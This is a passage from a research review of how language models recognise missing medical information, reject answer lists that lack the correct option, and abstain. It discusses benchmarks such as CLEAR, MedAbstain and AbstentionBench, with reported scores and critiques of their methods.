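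The main dataset has 24,367 hospital notes from Boston, covering 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. The researchers removed the diagnosis from each note, and a group of language-model agents marked most of the evidence for it. They then hid part of that evidence in half of the notes, and medical experts checked that the changes had not altered the underlying diagnosis.

Four open models with 70 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 17,057 of these notes using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The training examples taught them to name the disease, cite the evidence, decide whether it was sufficient and explain any gap. The models learned by imitating labelled answers, without reinforcement learning.

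Before fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the best of the four models at recognizing uncertainty, scoring only 0.057. Afterwards the four scored between 0.594 and 0.658. Half the notes were incomplete, so a model that called every note uncertain would be right half the time, and the 0.057 is probably the share of incomplete notes that the model flagged rather than its overall accuracy. F1, which also penalizes false alarms, rose from at most 0.102 to between 0.644 and 0.709. Because each model is compared with itself, these gains are good evidence that fine-tuning can train models to detect missing information.

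The skill of recognizing uncertainty transferred only partly. The average recognition score was 0.471 on six diseases absent from the training data and 0.497 on notes from a Minnesota hospital system. On those six diseases, the fine-tuned models named the right disease less than 30% of the time. The models explained uncertainty less well than they recognized it, scoring 0.214 to 0.245 even on diseases in the training data.

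Zhou and colleagues also gave larger models 20 published case reports, with the true diagnosis and its criteria, and asked only whether the evidence was sufficient. OpenAI's o1 was right on 45% and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 on 65%, while the ConfiDx models scored at least 80%. Each case counts for five percentage points, so the ranking of the larger models means little.

The editorial *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training makes models more useful to physicians. In a test on 200 notes, experts who used ConfiDx did 10.7% better at recognizing uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it, but their diagnoses hardly improved. Experts alone still outperformed ConfiDx alone on all four tasks.

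Hiding evidence also creates simpler uncertainty than doctors usually face. A real note may contain conflicting findings, or lack a test result because the doctor was thinking of another disease and didn't order the test. ConfiDx can identify the criterion a patient has not met, which suggests what to test next, but it does not give each remaining diagnosis a probability. For the man with chest pain, it might flag the heart attack as unconfirmed without showing whether the chance of a torn aorta was 4% or 40%.

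## Rejecting every offered answer: the "none of the above" tests

The answers a model is offered may all be wrong. If a doctor asks whether a man's chest pain is reflux, a strained muscle or anxiety, but the cause is a torn aorta, the useful reply is that none of the three fits. The nearest equivalent in a multiple-choice exam is "none of the above".

A model only has to rank the options to choose the best one. It can pick nitrofurantoin for the pregnant woman because it looks better than the other drugs, without deciding whether it is good enough. If an examiner deletes nitrofurantoin, another drug comes first, perhaps ceftriaxone. To reject the whole list, the model has to decide whether ceftriaxone is good enough, which it can't do just by comparing it with the other options.

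That standard can be unclear. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for exam writers, warns against using "none of the above" in questions of judgement, because the test-taker must weigh each option against every unlisted one. Ceftriaxone would probably cure the woman's infection, so whether "none of the above" is right depends on whether the question asks for a drug that works or the best drug there is.

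### How often exams reward a rejection

Exam writers often use "none of the above" as filler. It is a wrong option in the nitrofurantoin question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* prints a MedMCQA question about vaccine vial monitors (labels that change colour with heat) in which it is also wrong. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, say that the option is common in multiple-choice questions but tends not to be the correct answer. There seems to be no published count of how often it is correct in MedQA or MedMCQA.

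The frequency matters because an accuracy-only reward gives 1 for "none of the above" whenever it matches the answer key, but never rewards "I don't know". What a model learns about "none of the above" therefore depends on the exam.

Suppose "none of the above" is correct in 2% of the questions that offer it. Suppose also that a model's reasoning rules out every other option in 90% of the questions where "none of the above" is correct and, by mistake, in 5% of the questions where it isn't. When the reasoning has ruled out every other option, "none of the above" still has only a 27% chance of being right. If the most plausible listed option has a 37% chance, the model will score better by overriding its reasoning and choosing that option. A model trained on such an exam could learn to override its rejections, which would be a good policy except when the right answer isn't listed.

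### Replacing the correct option

Sánchez Salido and colleagues turned this into a general test. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. The method is automatic and works for any subject, although they first filtered out unsuitable questions. They used it on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on 950 unpublished questions from Spanish university entrance exams.

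Accuracy on MMLU in English fell by an average of 57% in relative terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from 86% to 40%, a loss of 46 percentage points but a relative drop of 53%. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 66% to 9%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A model that merely failed to work out the answer would not do that badly, so it must have been avoiding the "none of the above" option.

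Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of memorization, because the new correct answer has no connection to anything about the topic in the model's training data. The smaller average drop on the unpublished exam, 50%, fits this interpretation, although the two sets of questions also differ in subject and level. But the researchers also suggest that models learned during pretraining that "none of the others" is usually wrong. That association would lower the score of even a model that reasons well, so the drop doesn't measure memorization alone.

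The two reasoning models in the study had the smallest relative drops on MMLU in English. DeepSeek-R1-70B fell from 72% to 60% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 89% to 65%. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an earlier version of the model DeepSeek-R1-70B was built on, fell from 78% to 30%. This near-paired comparison favours the reasoning model. The advantage was less consistent in Spanish, where DeepSeek-R1-70B fell from 72% to 44%, a larger relative drop than GPT-4o's. The prompts didn't ask the ordinary models for a chain of thought, so the benefit might come from writing out the steps rather than from the training.

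In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to medicine and prompted all six models to reason step by step. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and they kept the 68 questions where it was.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in percentage points |
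|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's running text attributes three of the drops to the wrong models, but The Decoder reports them as the table does.

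The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, an average of 12.5 points compared with 33.8 for the other four models. If reinforcement learning simply destroyed the ability to reject every offered answer, the reasoning models would have lost more than the others. But this isn't a paired comparison, and both reasoning models are general-purpose, so the result doesn't show how accuracy-only training on medical exams affects this ability.

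The sample has only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini differ by five, too few to rank them. The 20-question gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B is much harder to attribute to chance. The published confidence intervals don't help much, because every endpoint is a multiple of 1/74, which suggests that Bedi and colleagues calculated them on 74 questions instead of 68.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their exam scores suggest. They argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. This argument goes a bit too far, since rejecting every listed answer requires a judgement that choosing one does not. Neither study tested people, and doctors who are used to exams might also hesitate to pick "none of the other answers".

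### The humility deficit

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the test. They gave 17 models questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of difficult real cases followed by the question "What would you do next?" The 15 open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, each answered 1,200 questions per dataset, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered 400. They varied the number of distractors, the wording of the rejection option and whether the prompt asked for a chain of thought, in more than 2.6 million runs.

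In one condition the correct answer was on the list with one or more distractors. In another, "None of the Above" took its place, and the prompt told the model to select it after ruling out everything else. Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two scores the humility deficit:

humility deficit = accuracy when the answer is present − rejection rate when it is absent.

With three distractors and no chain of thought, the results on the JAMA cases included these:

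| Model | Accuracy | Rejection rate | Humility deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

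Guo and colleagues report that the deficit grows with model size, which is true of the Llama and Gemma families. In Qwen-3 the deficit barely changes with size, and GPT-5.2 has a smaller deficit than GPT-4o.

The deficit also grows with model size partly because it can't exceed a model's accuracy. A model that gets 24% of the questions right can't have a deficit above 24 points, so small models have little room for one. Gemma-3 27B has a larger deficit than Gemma-3 1B even though it rejects bad lists more often, because its accuracy improved by more. The step from Llama-3.1 8B to 70B is the only one in the table where a larger model of the same family rejects fewer bad lists. According to the paper's discussion section, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy and the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in the paper's results it had the highest rejection rate on the JAMA cases.

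The absolute rates are more worrying than the trend. The average rejection rate on the JAMA cases was 26%, about what random guessing among four options would give, and every Gemma-3 model was below that. Even GPT-5.2 chose a wrong action about half the time when no correct one was offered.

Guo and colleagues find it counter-intuitive that models reject less often as the list gets longer. GPT-5.2 rejected 83.8% of lists with one distractor, 63.0% with two and 50.7% with three, while its accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 78.5%. Much of the drop in rejections is to be expected, because each added option is another chance for the model to find something acceptable. If its errors are independent, a model that correctly dismisses a single distractor 83.8% of the time will dismiss all three only 58.8% of the time (0.838³), which accounts for about 25 of the 33 points lost.

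### "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

The wording of the rejection option made a large difference. On JAMA cases where every other option was wrong, GPT-5.2 chose the rejection option about 50% of the time when it was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Averages over all 17 models followed the same order on all three datasets.

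One objection is that a test-taker wouldn't read "I need assistance" as an answer to "What would you do next?" Even "I don't know" may be inaccurate. If the model has identified nitrofurantoin as the drug the woman needs, but it isn't among the options, "none of the above" is the only truthful choice.

The objection explains why a model would prefer "none of the above" when it has the choice, but not why it would pick a wrong treatment when "I don't know" is the only alternative. Each wording also came with its own instructions, so the models didn't have to guess what the option was for. A 25-point difference means that in roughly a quarter of the cases, whether GPT-5.2 chose a wrong action depended on how the alternative was worded. A hospital that gives its software an "ask a colleague" button can't assume that the model will use it as often as it would reject every listed answer in an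 exam.

Guo and colleagues then offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together. They instructed the models to choose the first if they could confidently rule out every answer and the second if they were too unsure to make a diagnosis. The models chose "I don't know" for only 8% of MedMCQA questions, 9% of MedQA questions and 5% of JAMA cases, and a wrong answer for 63%, 52% and 71%. GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty in fewer than 1% of cases on every dataset. This fits the overconfidence that other studies have found, since a model with high confidence in a wrong answer would be unlikely to choose "I don't know".

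The paper also claims that merely adding "I don't know" to the list can make models choose more wrong answers. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is thin. Without a chain of thought, its wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. With 400 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so changes this small could be noise. For several small models, wrong answers on the two exam datasets rose by 10 to 30 points when the models reasoned step by step, but fell when they answered directly.

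Adding an option to abstain seems to have little effect on multiple-choice accuracy when the right answer is on the list. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty (2025)* added an "Unknown" option to ordinary multiple-choice questions, including MedQA, and found only small fluctuations. Adding the same option to true/false logic questions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The effect therefore depends on the task, so comparisons between "none of the above" results and benchmarks that offer a separate option to abstain, such as *Knowing When to Abstain (2026)*, call for care.

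### Chain of thought and GPT-5.2's missing reasoning setting

Asking for a chain of thought helped models reject bad lists more than it helped them find right answers. With three distractors, the average changes in percentage points were:

| Dataset | Change in rejection rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | +8.5 | +0.6 |
| MedQA | +4.0 | +0.7 |
| JAMA cases | +2.4 | −2.0 |

This makes sense if writing out the steps leads a model to check each option separately instead of picking the most familiar one. But the gains are small, and the effect varies widely between models. Llama-3.1 8B rejected 78.2% of bad MedQA lists when it answered directly and about 53% when it reasoned first.

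A chain of thought lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10.0 points on MedMCQA, 11.5 on MedQA and 13.2 on the JAMA cases. Losses this large are surprising for such a strong model, and the set-up may have contributed to them.

GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning was probably off. Guo and colleagues list the model as "GPT-5.2 Chat" and don't report a reasoning setting. In the direct-answer condition, they told it to output a single token. They also ran every model at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that Sánchez Salido and colleagues could not adjust for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. So the 50%, 25% and 20% figures should not be read as results for a reasoning model.

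Guo and colleagues attribute the humility deficit to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that raters prefer and may make models comply too readily. They didn't compare models before and after such training, so this explanation is a hypothesis, as is the idea that accuracy-only rewards caused their results.

### Distractors that are nearly right

A model that picks ceftriaxone after the examiner replaces the correct answer, nitrofurantoin, with "None of the other answers" may not have made much of a mistake. In Bedi and colleagues' study, a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct for only 68 of 100 questions. In the other 32, presumably at least one remaining option was defensible or the substitution didn't make sense.

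CLEAR reports no such check, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how close each distractor was to the correct answer. If about a third of their MedQA questions had the same problem, a perfect model would choose "None of the Above" only about 68% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 74.0% of the time with three distractors. Its accuracy was 92.2%, so its measured humility deficit was 18 points, but flawed questions could account for all of it.

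Near-right distractors can't account for all the failures. GPT-4o rejected 59.0% of the unchecked MedQA answer lists in CLEAR but only 48.5% of the lists that Bedi and colleagues' clinician had checked. The prompts differed, but if near-right distractors were the main cause of GPT-4o's failures, it should have done much better on the checked lists.

This objection applies more strongly to the JAMA cases, because "What would you do next?" is a question of judgement, and exam writers are told to avoid "none of the above" in such questions. A second-best test or treatment could be reasonable care, so the 50% rejection rate may understate GPT-5.2's judgement by a lot. The objection doesn't explain the effect of wording, though, because the distractors were equally good whether the last option was "None of the Above" or "I don't know".

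### Newer models on questions with checkable answers

Mathematics avoids most of this ambiguity. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions, after filtering out those where an equivalent answer might remain. The models could choose a remaining option or write "ABSTAIN", and the prompt told them to abstain if no option was valid.

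A model that picks an option from a list with no correct answer may have failed to recognize that the list is bad, or it may be unable to do the problem. To separate the two, Kim and Jung looked at the questions that each model had answered correctly in every run of the original test, which showed that it could reliably find the right answer. With that answer removed, GPT-5 still chose an invalid option on 10.2% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%.

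Reasoning models again did better than non-reasoning models from the same company. The rate was 12.8% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 27.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and 15.5% for GPT-5-nano, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano. The GPT-5 models are also a newer generation, so reasoning training is only one possible cause of the difference.

Instructions mattered more than penalties. When the prompt stated the scoring but didn't mention that every option might be invalid, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option on 31.2% of the questions it could solve. With an explicit warning, the rate fell to 9.1%. Raising the penalty for a wrong choice from 0.5 to 2 points made almost no difference, but even 2 points is a mild penalty. With 4 points for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, the threshold rule favours answering whenever the model's chance of being right exceeds 20% at a 1-point penalty, or 33%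 at a 2-point penalty.

Medicine may be harder than mathematics in this respect. Kim and Jung tested GPT-5-mini on 340 four-option questions from a mix of subjects. It chose an invalid option on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, more than three times its rate in mathematics. They warn against comparing the two rates directly, because the question sets differ in several ways and some ambiguous items may have survived the filter.

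### Rejecting a list that contains the answer

CLEAR never offers "None of the Above" alongside the correct answer, so a model that always chose it would get a perfect rejection rate. When Llama-3.1 8B answered directly, it rejected 78.2% of MedQA lists that lacked the correct answer, more than GPT-5.2 did, but it chose the correct answer only 62.1% of the time when that answer was listed. Its high rejection rate may reflect unusual caution or just a bias toward choosing "None of the Above".

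Telling these apart requires a second test in which "none of the above" is available but wrong. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering (2026)* ran both tests on models that answer questions about images. The models sometimes rejected the list even when it contained the correct answer. When the correct answer was absent, two models rejected nearly every list whose distractors came from unrelated subjects, but in a harder version they rejected only 20.0% and 11.3% of the lists, even when given the class names. Distractors in medical questions rarely come from unrelated subjects, so the harder version is more relevant.

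False rejections matter because most lists that a doctor gives a model will probably contain the right answer. Suppose 5 lists in 100 don't, and a model rejects 80% of those but also 20% of the rest. It will correctly reject four of the five lists that lack the right answer and wrongly reject 19 of the 95 that contain it. When that model answers "none of these", it will be wrong about four times in five.

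## Abstaining when information or knowledge is missing

A model may have good reason to say "I don't know" even when the right answer is among the answer options. The question may leave out a fact that anyone would need to answer it, or the model may lack the necessary medical knowledge.

Suppose a pregnant woman with a bladder infection asks whether she can take nitrofurantoin but doesn't say how far along she is. Doctors avoid the drug near the due date, so even a specialist couldn't give her a yes or no. Now suppose a man asks whether a new drug could have caused his hearing loss, and the model never learned about several such cases published in a journal. His question is complete, and a specialist who had read the journal could answer it.

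The test for telling the two situations apart is whether a doctor with every textbook and journal at hand could answer from the question alone. The model can solve the woman's problem by asking one clarifying question, but nothing the man could add would give it the case reports it lacks, so it should look them up or refer him.

### Removing the key fact from an exam question

MedAbstain, the benchmark in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tests both situations. It takes 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical exam questions, and presents each in four versions:

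- the original question
- the original question with an option to abstain
- the question with one key fact removed
- the question with the fact removed and an option to abstain.

GPT-4.1-mini made the incomplete versions by listing the facts in each question, picking the one most needed to answer correctly, and rewriting the question without it. If a model abstains on a complete question, it should be because the model lacks the knowledge to answer, since only the incomplete questions are missing information.

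These are some of the MedQA results for models that answered directly, without seeing example questions. The accuracy figures come from the versions without an option to abstain.

| Model | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, fact removed | Abstained, complete | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 56% | 3% | 4% |
| phi-4 | 69% | 54% | 1% | 3% |
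| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 48% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 43% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26% | 23% | 41% | 39% |

Removing the key fact lowered the first five models' accuracy by 11 to 15 points, but three of them hardly abstained more often. Larger models didn't abstain more reliably. Qwen3 0.6B abstained on about 40% of questions whether or not the key fact was included. This is more reasonable than it seems, because its accuracy on these five-option questions was barely above chance even when they were complete.

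Qwen2.5 7B abstained often, but not very selectively. When it could abstain on complete questions, it did so on 38% of them, and its accuracy fell from 54% to 38%. If its other answers stayed the same, about 42% of its abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. That is only a little better than abstaining at random, which would have replaced right answers 54% of the time.

A model may not need to abstain on every incomplete question, since GPT-4.1 still answered 69% of them correctly. Human annotators checked 49 incomplete questions and judged that an expert would abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models examined abstained on five of those 38 (13%) and on two of the other 11. Seven abstentions are too few to estimate how often abstaining was justified, but the 33 missed cases suggest that these models often answer when they should abstain.

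The prompt may account for some of them. It told the models that only one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it, which sounds like an instruction to answer. The GPT results also call for caution, because all four GPT models have exactly zero recorded abstentions in every condition on both datasets, and some of their chain-of-thought results are identical to four decimal places for complete and incomplete questions. This looks more like an error in processing the results than actual model behavior.

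### Conformal prediction

Abstention rates can't show how uncertain a model is when it does answer. For that, MedAbstain uses conformal prediction, the method that StratCP extends, to turn a model's probabilities into a set of answers that should contain the correct one for at least 90% of questions. The simpler of the benchmark's two versions works as follows:

1. Set aside 30% of the questions, about 300 per dataset, for calibration.
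2. For each of these, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model nearly missed the right answer or missed it altogether.
3. Find the cutoff that 90% of the scores do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new question, keep every option whose own score is 0.85 or less. These are the options with a probability of at least 0.15.

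Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to nitrofurantoin, 0.25 to ceftriaxone, 0.12 to ampicillin, 0.08 to ciprofloxacin and 0.05 to doxycycline. Only the first two reach the 0.15 threshold, so the prediction set is {nitrofurantoin, ceftriaxone}. If the model gave nitrofurantoin 0.90, the set would contain only that drug. A larger set means more uncertainty, and a hospital could have the software answer only when the set has one member.

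The 90% target holds because the correct option reached the cutoff for 90% of the calibration questions. As with StratCP, it holds on average and depends on new questions resembling the calibration ones. The second version scores each option by adding its probability to those of all more probable options. Nitrofurantoin would score 0.50, ceftriaxone 0.75 and ampicillin 0.87.

### Whether the option matters more than the missing fact

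*Knowing When to Abstain* reports as its main result that giving models an option to abstain increases uncertainty far more than removing information does. This is true of the typical model in the study when uncertainty is measured by set size, but the comparison has two problems.

Allowing a model to abstain adds one more option that the set can contain. When GPT-4.1-nano answered MedQA questions with a chain of thought, its average set grew from exactly 5 options to exactly 6 once it could abstain, though it never did. Its sets contained every available option in both conditions, so the increase is not evidence of a change in its uncertainty.

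The result also reverses for the strongest models. When models answered MedQA directly without examples, removing the fact increased uncertainty more than adding the option to abstain for the four most accurate models (GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1 8B, phi-4 and GPT-4o). GPT-4.1's average set grew from 1.94 options to 2.65 when the fact was missing and to 2.05 when it could abstain. These models' probabilities changed when the fact was missing, even though their answers seldom indicated that anything was missing.

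The abstention option's effect on behaviour is partly built into the test, because a model that must choose a letter can't abstain without it. Asking for a chain of thought made a negligible difference to abstention on average, as did showing the models four similar questions with answers. But on incomplete MedQA questions, these examples raised Qwen3 8B's abstention rate from 13% to 29% and lowered Qwen3 14B's from 28% to 10%.

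### Qwen with thinking on and off

Qwen3 models have an optional reasoning stage called thinking mode. In the MedAbstain study, turning it on slightly raised accuracy, slightly shrank the simpler method's prediction sets, and made models a little less likely to abstain. The effect on abstention varied by model. On incomplete MedQA questions, turning thinking on lowered Qwen3 14B's abstention rate from 28% to 19% but raised Qwen3 8B's from 13% to 21%.

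The published numbers probably don't measure the effect of thinking. On incomplete AMBOSS questions, Qwen3 14B's abstention rate with thinking is 23.3%, which is the average of two rates the paper reports elsewhere for direct answers, 31.4% without examples and 15.1% with them. The same is true of the four smaller Qwen3 models, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The comparison also includes Qwen2.5 models, which have no thinking mode. It is therefore very weak evidence that reasoning reduces abstention in medicine.

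### Hiding the question

Models may rarely abstain because they don't realize that abstaining is acceptable. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues addressed this possibility with the MedQAbstain benchmark in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (ACL 2026). They removed the correct answer from standard medical questions, added the option "I abstain", and described the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences.

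Removing the correct answer from a multiple-choice question tests whether a model will reject a bad list of options, as the test by Guo and colleagues does. It does not test how the model handles missing information or missing knowledge.

MedQAbstain also hides the question itself, so the model sees only a list of possible answers. Cocchieri and colleagues found that state-of-the-art models rarely abstained even then. The models seem to have chosen an answer because they were given a list of options. Medical overconfidence is a poor explanation, since there was no case to judge. Low abstention rates on ordinary multiple-choice tests may partly reflect the same tendency.

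### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is broader and mostly not medical. It combines 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Many lack a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram. Others require knowledge the model lacks because they concern events after its training. The rest have false premises, depend on personal opinion, or have answers that nobody knows.

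The models gave free-text answers, and a language model classified each as abstaining or not, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time. The definition of abstention was generous, since expressing uncertainty or caveats could count. The main measure was recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained 24% less on average than the non-reasoning models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. The models often invented the missing facts. Sometimes they expressed doubt in the chain of thought but still gave a definite answer.

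Both models learned from written reasoning, not from an accuracy-only reward. Tülu 3, an open series of models, provides a better test of reinforcement learning because it has a published checkpoint after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell after the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and instruction-following, and the results were consistent at 70 billion parameters. Most of the medical evidence lacks this kind of paired comparison between a model before and after a training stage.

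In Tülu 3, abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, so the reward isn't the only cause. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions. A medical model fine-tuned only on solved exam questions could have the same problem.

Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A system prompt describing when not to answer made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more, without many more unnecessary abstentions, so the models had some ability to abstain without retraining.

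The average decline is weak evidence about medicine. Abstention recall was close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset in the benchmark, and reasoning training can hardly reduce abstention in a model that already almost never abstains.

A later paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), cites a separate study by Song, Shi and Zhao that also found weaker abstention in reasoning models. The paper's own experiments indicate that these models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that training changes models' outputs more than what they can detect, as the work on confidence after GRPO also suggested.

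DeepSeek-R1-70B did much better than an ordinary Llama model on the "none of the above" tests in English, which seems to point the other way. But a model can reject a list by eliminating each answer, whereas with a missing fact it has to detect that it needs something it wasn't given. Reasoning training could plausibly make a model better at elimination but less likely to abstain when it detects that a fact is missing.

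### An insurance decision with a fact missing

Real tasks rarely come with a list of answers and an option to abstain. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a task closer to office work, in which a model reads South Korea's national insurance guidelines and a short patient record, then decides whether the insurer should pay for a cancer drug. Because the model is given the rules, the task mainly tests how it handles missing information.

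For example, insurance covers topotecan given alone for recurrent cervical cancer if it is the second line of treatment. A patient with a recurrence is therefore eligible on her second line, ineligible on her first, and undeterminable if the record omits the line of treatment. The prompt defined all three outcomes, and the benchmark has 74 cases of each.

The models recognized 93% to 99% of eligible cases and 86% to 97% of ineligible ones, but did much worse on undeterminable cases:

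| Model | Correctly called undeterminable | Wrongly called eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 55.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6% | 50.0% |

Of the 235 errors across the six models, 196 involved filling in a missing fact, and in only 19 did a model treat information it had as missing. Whether a model wrongly calls a patient eligible or ineligible is less informative, because in an undeterminable case the patient meets every condition that the model can check, so a model that overlooks the missing fact will naturally call the patient eligible.

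Some of these failures may come from misreading the rules. The models recognized 79% of undeterminable cases for cervical cancer but only 17% for uterine cancer. Seo and colleagues link this gap to the complexity of the rules, although the ovarian rules had the same average number of conditions as the uterine rules and the models recognized 63.5% of those cases. The uterine rules did include the most complicated individual treatments, with up to 11 conditions. Most models also missed a requirement, found only in footnotes, that only certain hospitals may prescribe some immunotherapy drugs. A model that overlooks the footnotes won't know that it needs information about the hospital. Telling the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

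The benchmark is also stricter than medical practice. If a record mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may reasonably infer that there wasn't any, while an insurance reviewer has to treat the history as missing. A model that makes the doctor's inference breaks an administrative rule, but it might be reasoning much as a doctor would. Seo and colleagues didn't test human reviewers under the same conditions, so it isn't clear how often people would make that inference too.

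### From multiple choice to conversation

Abstention rates vary too much across these tests for a multiple-choice score to predict how often a model will abstain with a patient. GPT-4.1 never abstained in MedAbstain, while the newer GPT-5.4 recognized 45% of undeterminable insurance cases. The tests differed in their instructions as well as their models. The insurance prompt specified exactly when to choose "undeterminable", whereas MedAbstain's prompt called for a best effort at the correct answer.

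Multiple-choice tests could make a model look worse than it is in conversation. In a conversation, the model can ask the pregnant woman how far along she is, or give her a separate answer for each stage of pregnancy. Both are better than just abstaining, but a model that has to pick a letter can't do either.

But exams and forms also give a model an explicit option to abstain, which patients' questions lack. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt improved abstention, which suggests that mentioning the option matters. An insurance reviewer whose form includes "undeterminable" as an answer will probably catch more missing facts than a patient who just asks whether her treatment is covered.

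## Hallucination: kinds of false medical content and their measured rates

When a record leaves out a fact, a model that fails to abstain often invents one, as in the study of cancer drug insurance. The invented fact is a hallucination in the sense used so far, a false or unsupported claim. Researchers also use the word in other senses, which is one reason published medical hallucination rates range from about 2% to over 80%.

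### One response, seven scores

Suppose a researcher adds a made-up detail to the case of the pregnant woman with a bladder infection: her level of "velorin", a blood marker that doesn't exist, is high. A model responds with six sentences:

1. She has a bladder infection that has not reached her kidneys.
2. Her high velorin confirms that bacteria are the cause.
3. She is allergic to penicillin.
4. Nitrofurantoin is safe right up to delivery.
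5. A 2019 trial in 4,000 pregnant women proved this.
6. The answer is E, nitrofurantoin.

The final answer is correct. Sentence 2 accepts the planted detail, and sentence 3 is an unsupported claim about the patient, because the case mentions no allergy. Sentence 4 is a false claim about medicine, since doctors avoid the drug near the due date. Suppose that the trial in sentence 5 never took place.

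| What counts as a hallucination | Sentences counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong final answer | None | 0% |
| A false medical fact | 4 | 1 of 6 sentences (17%) |
| An unsupported claim about the patient | 3 | 1 of 6 sentences (17%) |
| A fabricated citation | 5 | 1 of 1 citations (100%) |
| Acceptance of a planted detail | 2 | 1 of 1 planted details (100%) |
| Any false or unsupported sentence | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 of 6 sentences (67%) |
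| Any response with such a sentence | Whole response | 1 of 1 responses (100%) |

Each kind of false content also has to be checked against a different reference. A textbook can show that sentence 4 is false, but it can't show whether this woman has an allergy. Her record can, but a checker that relies on the record would accept that her velorin is high, because the record lists it as high.

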